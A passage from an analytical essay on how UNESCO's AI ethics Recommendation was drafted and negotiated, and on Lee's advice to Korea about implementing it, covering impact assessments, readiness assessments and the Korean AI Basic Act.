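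Other amendments did more to address the danger. The experts had called for independent oversight of personal data that "respects data sovereignty". In the June text, UNESCO instead asks for oversight that "keeps individuals in control of their personal data". Governments added that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the experts had not mentioned in either draft. Governments also called for respect for Indigenous Peoples' "self-governance of their data", which recognises a claim a community could make against its own state. However, these provisions all use "should", while the sentence on national sovereignty uses "must".

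Lee connects the dispute with benefit sharing, the idea that people and countries whose data go into AI should share in the gains. Benefit sharing would answer the complaint about exploitation more directly than sovereignty does, because a state can control data without sharing the proceeds with the people who supplied it. In May the experts explained fairness mainly as avoiding bias. In September they added that fairness implies sharing the benefits of AI, and gave the most technologically advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced. Governments later changed "obligation" to "responsibility".

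Under both wordings, richer countries should give others access to AI and a part in developing it. The farmers in the example might get better forecasts or training, but would have no claim to a share of the company's revenue.

Lee preferred to treat data as a public good under trusted governance, though he thought this unlikely to happen. The idea is attractive because using data doesn't use it up. A hospital's scans can train a hundred systems as easily as one, so a company or state that keeps them to itself wastes much of their value. But personal data also needs protection, so a trusted body would have to decide who may use it and for what.

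The drafts were closer to this than his pessimism might suggest. In May, UNESCO's experts asked states to work towards a "Commons approach to data", with high-quality datasets in a shared and secure space. In September they limited this to cases "where appropriate" but added that states should encourage companies to share data for research or public benefit. Governments kept the passage and added innovation as another purpose for sharing data.

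But companies were only encouraged to share their data, and a company whose advantage lies in its data has little reason to give it to competitors, so Lee's doubts were reasonable. His proposal also depends heavily on the word "trusted". If an authoritarian government ran the common pool, it would gain the access he had warned about, so the proposal is safest in countries where he had less reason to worry in the first place.

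### Living in harmony

The May version included "living in harmony" among its values. The experts used the phrase to mean that people are interconnected, and that AI should not divide them, turn groups against each other or threaten their coexistence with nature. In September they renamed the value "living in harmony and peace" and extended it to all living creatures.

Lee reports that German and other delegations objected because totalitarian regimes had used the word "harmony" to support repression. If harmony is an official value, a government can treat its critics as disrupting it. In China, for example, Hu Jintao's government made a "harmonious society" its goal in the 2000s, and internet users began to say that censored posts had been "harmonised".

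The September draft gave the objectors more to worry about than the May version. UNESCO's experts now called for a permanent search for "non-conflictual, peaceful relations, tending towards consensus with others". Taken literally, this counts against ordinary democratic opposition, since strikes and election campaigns are conflicts.

African states and several experts defended the word "harmony". An exchange in the 2021 negotiations helps explain why. Britain asked where the paragraph on interconnectedness came from. According to UNESCO's record, it came from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The record cites the translation "I am, because we are" and a passage in which the philosopher Mogobe Ramose argues that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without the other.

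Harmony in Ubuntu means something very different from what the objectors feared. In both 2020 drafts, the experts described each person as part of a larger whole, which is harmed whenever other people are "diminished in any way". This closely resembles Desmond Tutu's account of Ubuntu, in which the torture or oppression of others diminishes everyone. A government that jails its critics would be destroying harmony in this sense. The defenders could also point to the preamble, where the experts complained that poorer countries were underrepresented in debates on AI ethics. Removing a value with African roots because of the word's history elsewhere would have been hard to reconcile with that complaint.

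The defenders explained the paragraph's meaning more accurately, but the objectors better understood how governments might use it. Officials who quote the Recommendation will not necessarily know where a phrase came from, and neither draft mentions Ubuntu.

Lee cites a safeguard clause as protection against abusive readings. It bars anyone from interpreting the Recommendation as approval for acts "contrary to human rights, fundamental freedoms, human dignity" and concern for the environment. Lee places the clause in chapter VI, but it is the last paragraph of chapter VIII. The May version already contained the clause in nearly the same form, and UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics has a very similar article, so the experts probably did not write it to settle the argument about harmony.

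Under the clause, a government could not claim that UNESCO had approved censorship for the sake of harmony. But it could still argue that its censorship was a lawful limit on free expression and so not contrary to human rights. No tribunal enforces the Recommendation. In 2021 governments widened the clause to cover political and economic actors. They also added that nothing in the text affects states' "obligations or rights under international law", which preserves a government's sovereign powers as well as its duties.

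Lee predicted that the word "harmony" might disappear in the negotiations, and it did. The value became "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Governments removed "harmony" and "harmonious" from all three paragraphs under that heading, along with "non-conflictual", the reference to consensus and a closing phrase about "humankind as a collective". They added justice and a warning that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making". These changes fit the German objection, although UNESCO's record does not show who proposed them.

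The prediction was cautious, and Lee had already heard the objections that made it likely. He had less reason to foresee how much of the Ubuntu passage would remain. Governments kept the "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" and the idea that every human belongs to a greater whole. They also made that sentence more positive by adding that the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive".

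## Lee's advice to Korea on carrying out the Recommendation

Lee wrote his guide for Koreans who would have to act on the Recommendation, and he expected the word "ethics" to mislead them. Koreans tend to take 윤리, the usual translation, to mean personal right and wrong. In the UNESCO text, "ethics" means balancing several public values, such as safety, privacy and transparency.

Ethics in UNESCO's sense requires a ministry to have both a code of conduct for engineers and a procedure for settling conflicts between goals, such as accuracy and explainability in a hospital. Engineers can't settle these conflicts through good character alone, but a ministry that takes "ethics" to mean personal morality might write only the code.

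Lee also thought Korea could broker compromises between the leading AI powers and countries with little AI capacity, since it stands between the two, if its own ministries first agreed on a position. Korea has interests on both sides. It has AI companies that want to sell abroad, but in 2016 its government refused, on security grounds, to let Google take detailed map data out of the country. A trade ministry and a defence ministry will see such a request very differently, and a delegation can do little to help other countries compromise until its own ministries have settled the matter.

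Korea had a chance to play this role in May 2024, when it co-hosted the second international AI summit with Britain. In his 2024 issue brief, Lee notes that the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, stressed safety and that the Seoul summit added diversity and innovation.

The ministries have been slower to agree. 조 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* that on 6 November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, promised a common direction for ministries to follow when they write or amend AI laws. That should make Korean law more consistent, but Korea would still need an agreed position for negotiations abroad.

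UNESCO is also becoming a less useful place for Korea to mediate, because the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, is leaving. The country rejoined the organisation in July 2023 but announced two years later that it would leave again on 31 December 2026.

### Ethical impact assessment and the standard it needs

An ethical impact assessment examines one AI system. The assessor works out whom the system affects and how, compares those effects with the Recommendation's principles, and looks for ways to reduce any harm. Governments can do this before or after people start using the system. Lee considers the design stage ideal because the developer can still change the system in response.

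The expert group required such assessments in principle but left the method for later. Governments had little experience to draw on in 2020. Canada, one of the first to try, had only just made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for its federal departments. A questionnaire that suits a Canadian department may also be useless to a ministry with two technical staff. Leaving the method open fitted adaptive governance, the group's compromise on regulation, but it meant governments could support assessment without knowing how demanding it would be.

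UNESCO published its assessment method in 2023. According to Lee, it opens with questions about whether a system needs a full assessment, who is responsible for it and which outside groups should take part. Later questions cover the Recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight.

Lee's more basic worry about method came from Korea's official technology assessments, which sort a technology's effects into positive and negative. He argues that this fails when people disagree about the standard for judging those effects, and his example is the decline of printed books. Someone who values long, undistracted reading will count it as a loss, while someone who cares most about cheap access to texts may count it as progress. An assessor who labels it positive or negative has taken a side without saying so. New technology can also change the standard over time. For example,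 readers who grew up with screens may not miss paper.

This criticism is a good one for cultural effects, but it matters less where nearly everyone agrees on the standard, as with a medical system that misses tumours. An assessor also can't simply list disagreements, because ministers need an overall judgement before they can act. A better report might give the agreed harms first, then set out the disputed effects with the values on each side and leave the decision about those effects to public debate.

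UNESCO's method only partly avoids the problem. The Recommendation provides a shared standard, but its principles can conflict, and governments did not specify how much weight each should have.

### The readiness assessment

UNESCO's other tool, the readiness assessment, examines a whole country. Lee traces it to the consultations on the draft, when many governments supported the aims but said they lacked the money or administrative capacity to pursue them. Some didn't know how to turn the principles into policies that suited their institutions.

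The assessment begins with five general questions, including which ministry is responsible for AI and whether the government tells citizens when it uses automated systems to make decisions about them. Thirty indicators follow: eight on law, five on society and culture, ten on science and education, three on the economy and four on technical infrastructure. A team from UNESCO, its national commission, the government, universities and business then reports on what the country lacks and how it could improve. Lee describes this as a kind of consulting.

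By August 2024 Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had completed the assessment, and it was under way in 51 other countries. Lee observed that the Netherlands was the only technologically advanced country among them. He thought it unlikely that the United States, China, Britain, Japan or Korea would take part, since such countries already had their own AI strategies. They might even find the assessment a nuisance, because the assessors' conclusions could contradict those strategies. Korea had just announced that it wanted to be one of the world's top three AI powers and planned to set up a national AI committee that year, so Lee saw no pressing need for Korea to take the assessment.

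This was a reasonable prediction about governments, but it is weaker as advice to Korea, because a review that might contradict the national strategy is more useful than one sure to confirm it.

The results of the assessments better support Lee's conclusion, since many of the problems they identified hardly arise in Korea. UNESCO (2025) reports that 17% of people in rural Kenya had internet connections, compared with 44% in cities, and only 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills. But the assessors in Chile found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and sharing, and Lee himself had warned that Korea's ministries needed to agree with each other.

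UNESCO said in November 2025 that over 70 countries had completed or were still carrying out the assessment. Korea does not appear to be one of them. India has held consultations for its own assessment, so a country with large AI ambitions can still see a use for one. Japan has paid for assessments in 24 countries, mainly in Africa and small island states. Korea could do the same if it wants influence with countries that have little AI capacity.

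### What Lee counted as implementation

Korea had its own assessments by 2024, and Lee treated three of them as ways of carrying out the Recommendation.

| Institution | What it assesses | Basis | Position in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) | Ethical effects of AI services | Work for the science ministry | Framework published, first trial planned |
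| Korea Institute of Science and Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) | Economic, social, legal, environmental and gender effects of trustworthy and safe AI | Yearly technology assessment required by law | Under way |
| National Information Society Agency (NIA) | Social effects of AI services | Social impact assessment under the informatisation law | Trials in health and finance in 2023; education and transport planned |

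Lee calls KISDI's work the representative case. Its framework draws on UNESCO's method but tests services against the ten requirements of Korea's own AI ethics standards. KISDI also set out to maximise positive effects and minimise negative ones. Lee had criticised technology assessment for sorting effects into positive and negative, but he doesn't repeat the criticism in the brief.

KISTEP's assessment is harder to credit to UNESCO, because Korea has assessed new technologies under the same law since 2003 and would have done so in 2024 even without the Recommendation. Korea did choose a relevant subject that year, and Lee expected the assessment to combine expert analysis with discussion among ordinary citizens.

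In 2023, the NIA surveyed and interviewed only service providers and experts. A person whose bank used AI to reject their loan application could have told the NIA things that neither group knew. The NIA planned to include the general public the following year.

Lee says that from 2020 Korea developed its assessments independently, using UNESCO's mainly for reference. They can still count as carrying out the Recommendation, since a state can follow a recommendation by doing what it would have done anyway, but they are weak evidence that the Recommendation changed Korean policy.

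### Advice on companies, law and schools

Lee wanted assessors to help companies by showing them where they fall short and how to improve, rather than giving them a score. A company that expects help has more reason to be open about its problems, and a list of weaknesses is more useful to its engineers than a score. But this works only for companies that want to improve. Confidential advice to manufacturers also wouldn't help a hospital choose between their products, so some results need to be public.

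On law, Lee advised Korea to follow the international rules then taking shape and to be careful about adding requirements found only in Korea. He wanted the AI law then before the National Assembly to draw on UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and the World Bank's method for assessing a government's readiness to go digital. Korean AI companies need foreign customers, and a rule that exists only in Korea adds a cost that their competitors avoid.

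Lee had a rather cynical explanation of why large AI companies accept some regulation. Strict rules that only the biggest can afford may "kick away the ladder" from those trying to catch up. Even without that motive, a company that expects regulation has good reason to join the discussion early and steer it towards rules it can accept. On this reading, Korea should be wary of copying rules just because the leading companies support them, since most Korean companies are still trying to catch up. This is in some tension with his advice to follow international rules, which those same leading companies help to shape.

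The brief also shows that Lee's view of regulation had changed since 2020-21, when he favoured soft regulation. By 2024 he described regulation as a constant in international AI governance. He wrote that the leading countries had come to see grave risks in letting companies police their own very large generative models. He still preferred to help companies rather than punish them, but in his advice he now assumed that binding law was coming.

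That assumption has since become less secure. Lee had cited the American executive order of 2023 and the European Union's AI Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, according to the lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*.

Lee's advice on schools has held up better. The Recommendation had called for AI education for users and officials as well as developers. Lee says this might have looked overambitious in 2021, but ChatGPT then gave millions of people access to a system that makes things up. He thought Korean educators were quick to adopt AI but understood AI literacy too narrowly, as skill in using AI. In his view, using AI in education makes sense only if students also learn its limits and how to judge its output critically.

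A student who asks a chatbot for the causes of a war, for instance, needs to know enough history to notice if the answer includes a treaty that never existed. Korea's AI textbooks are an example of the eagerness Lee described. Schools began using them in March 2025, and in August the National Assembly downgraded them to supplementary material.

### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after Lee's brief. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people's safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Companies must check for themselves whether a product is high-impact before releasing it.

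The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, compares two hiring tools. One that corrects spelling in applications only assists the recruiter, while one that ranks applicants in effect decides who fails, even if a manager approves the list. Providers of high-impact systems must manage risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind a result, and protect users. The government has promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, though the duties already apply.

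The law's requirement for impact assessment is much weaker. Under Article 35, a company that provides high-impact AI must "make efforts" to assess the AI's effects on basic rights beforehand, and public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. A company can therefore skip the assessment without penalty, but it may lose public contracts. The article fits Lee's preference for encouragement and puts a procedure similar to UNESCO's into Korean law, as he had asked.

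The adopted Recommendation is more demanding. It asks that impact assessments cover labour rights, the environment and wider social effects as well as human rights, and that governments set out a procedure for ethical impact assessment, particularly for public authorities, with external review of the systems. In Korea, a welfare office buying a fraud-detection system must favour an assessed product, but Article 35 does not require it to do its own assessment.

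That gap has mattered more since 21 July 2026, when amendments took effect under which public institutions give AI products priority consideration, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

The Act has also tested Lee's caution about rules found only in Korea. Because of the European delay, Korean duties on hiring and credit systems now apply almost two years before the EU's. The period without fines eases the burden, but companies still have to review their products and keep records. Many are unsure what to do. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that the science ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output.

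### Whether Korea is an exemplary case

In the brief, Lee wrote that Korea's implementation would count as comparatively exemplary by any standard. He pointed out that the government had begun work on AI ethics principles at about the same time as UNESCO and had followed them with checklists for companies and certification of trustworthy AI.

The claim is plausible for 2024 because it says "comparatively". Few countries had several public institutes developing or testing AI assessments, and many governments were still telling UNESCO that they lacked the means to start. But "whatever standard" was too strong, because most of what Lee listed was voluntary, preparatory or still at the trial stage, and none of this activity showed that AI systems treated any Korean better as a result.

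Korean critics have since applied stricter standards. At an event in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said the Act was unclear about who had which duties, and that people lacked adequate procedures for establishing responsibility and getting redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). This is a serious gap because accountability and remedies are central to the Recommendation.

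Legislators have seen gaps as well. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills introduced in about six weeks to amend the Act. One would have the state designate and manage high-risk models, and another would treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact. But some would loosen the law, for example by exempting simple image editing from labelling. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that the National AI Strategy Committee has since decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and security, which the Act doesn't cover.

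Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs the International Association for AI Ethics, went further in an interview with 박 (2026), *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*. He said that Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a central body to deal with safety. The comparison with the United States is debatable, since Korea has a comprehensive AI law and the United States has none at the federal level. It is more convincing if Jeon meant enforcement, because Korea has suspended its fines.

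The objection that Korea is judging its own case is also partly justified. Lee helped draft the Recommendation and has long taken part in the technology assessments he counted in Korea's favour. The Korean National Commission for UNESCO published his brief with money from the foreign ministry, and one of the two experts who commented on an earlier version worked at KISDI, whose framework he praised. The brief discloses these institutional ties, but not Lee's part in the drafting or the assessments. None of this makes his facts wrong, but everyone involved had some reason to see Korea's record favourably.

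Lee suggested that Korea use the UNESCO and World Bank questionnaires to find its own weaknesses. That would be cheap, and the government could publish the answers for critics to check, but ministries would still be assessing their own work. Countries that take the full assessment get a team that includes members from outside government, and other countries have discussed their reports at UNESCO's 2025 forum on AI ethics. Korea would lose little by accepting the same scrutiny, and if Lee is right about its record, it would gain independent evidence of that record.
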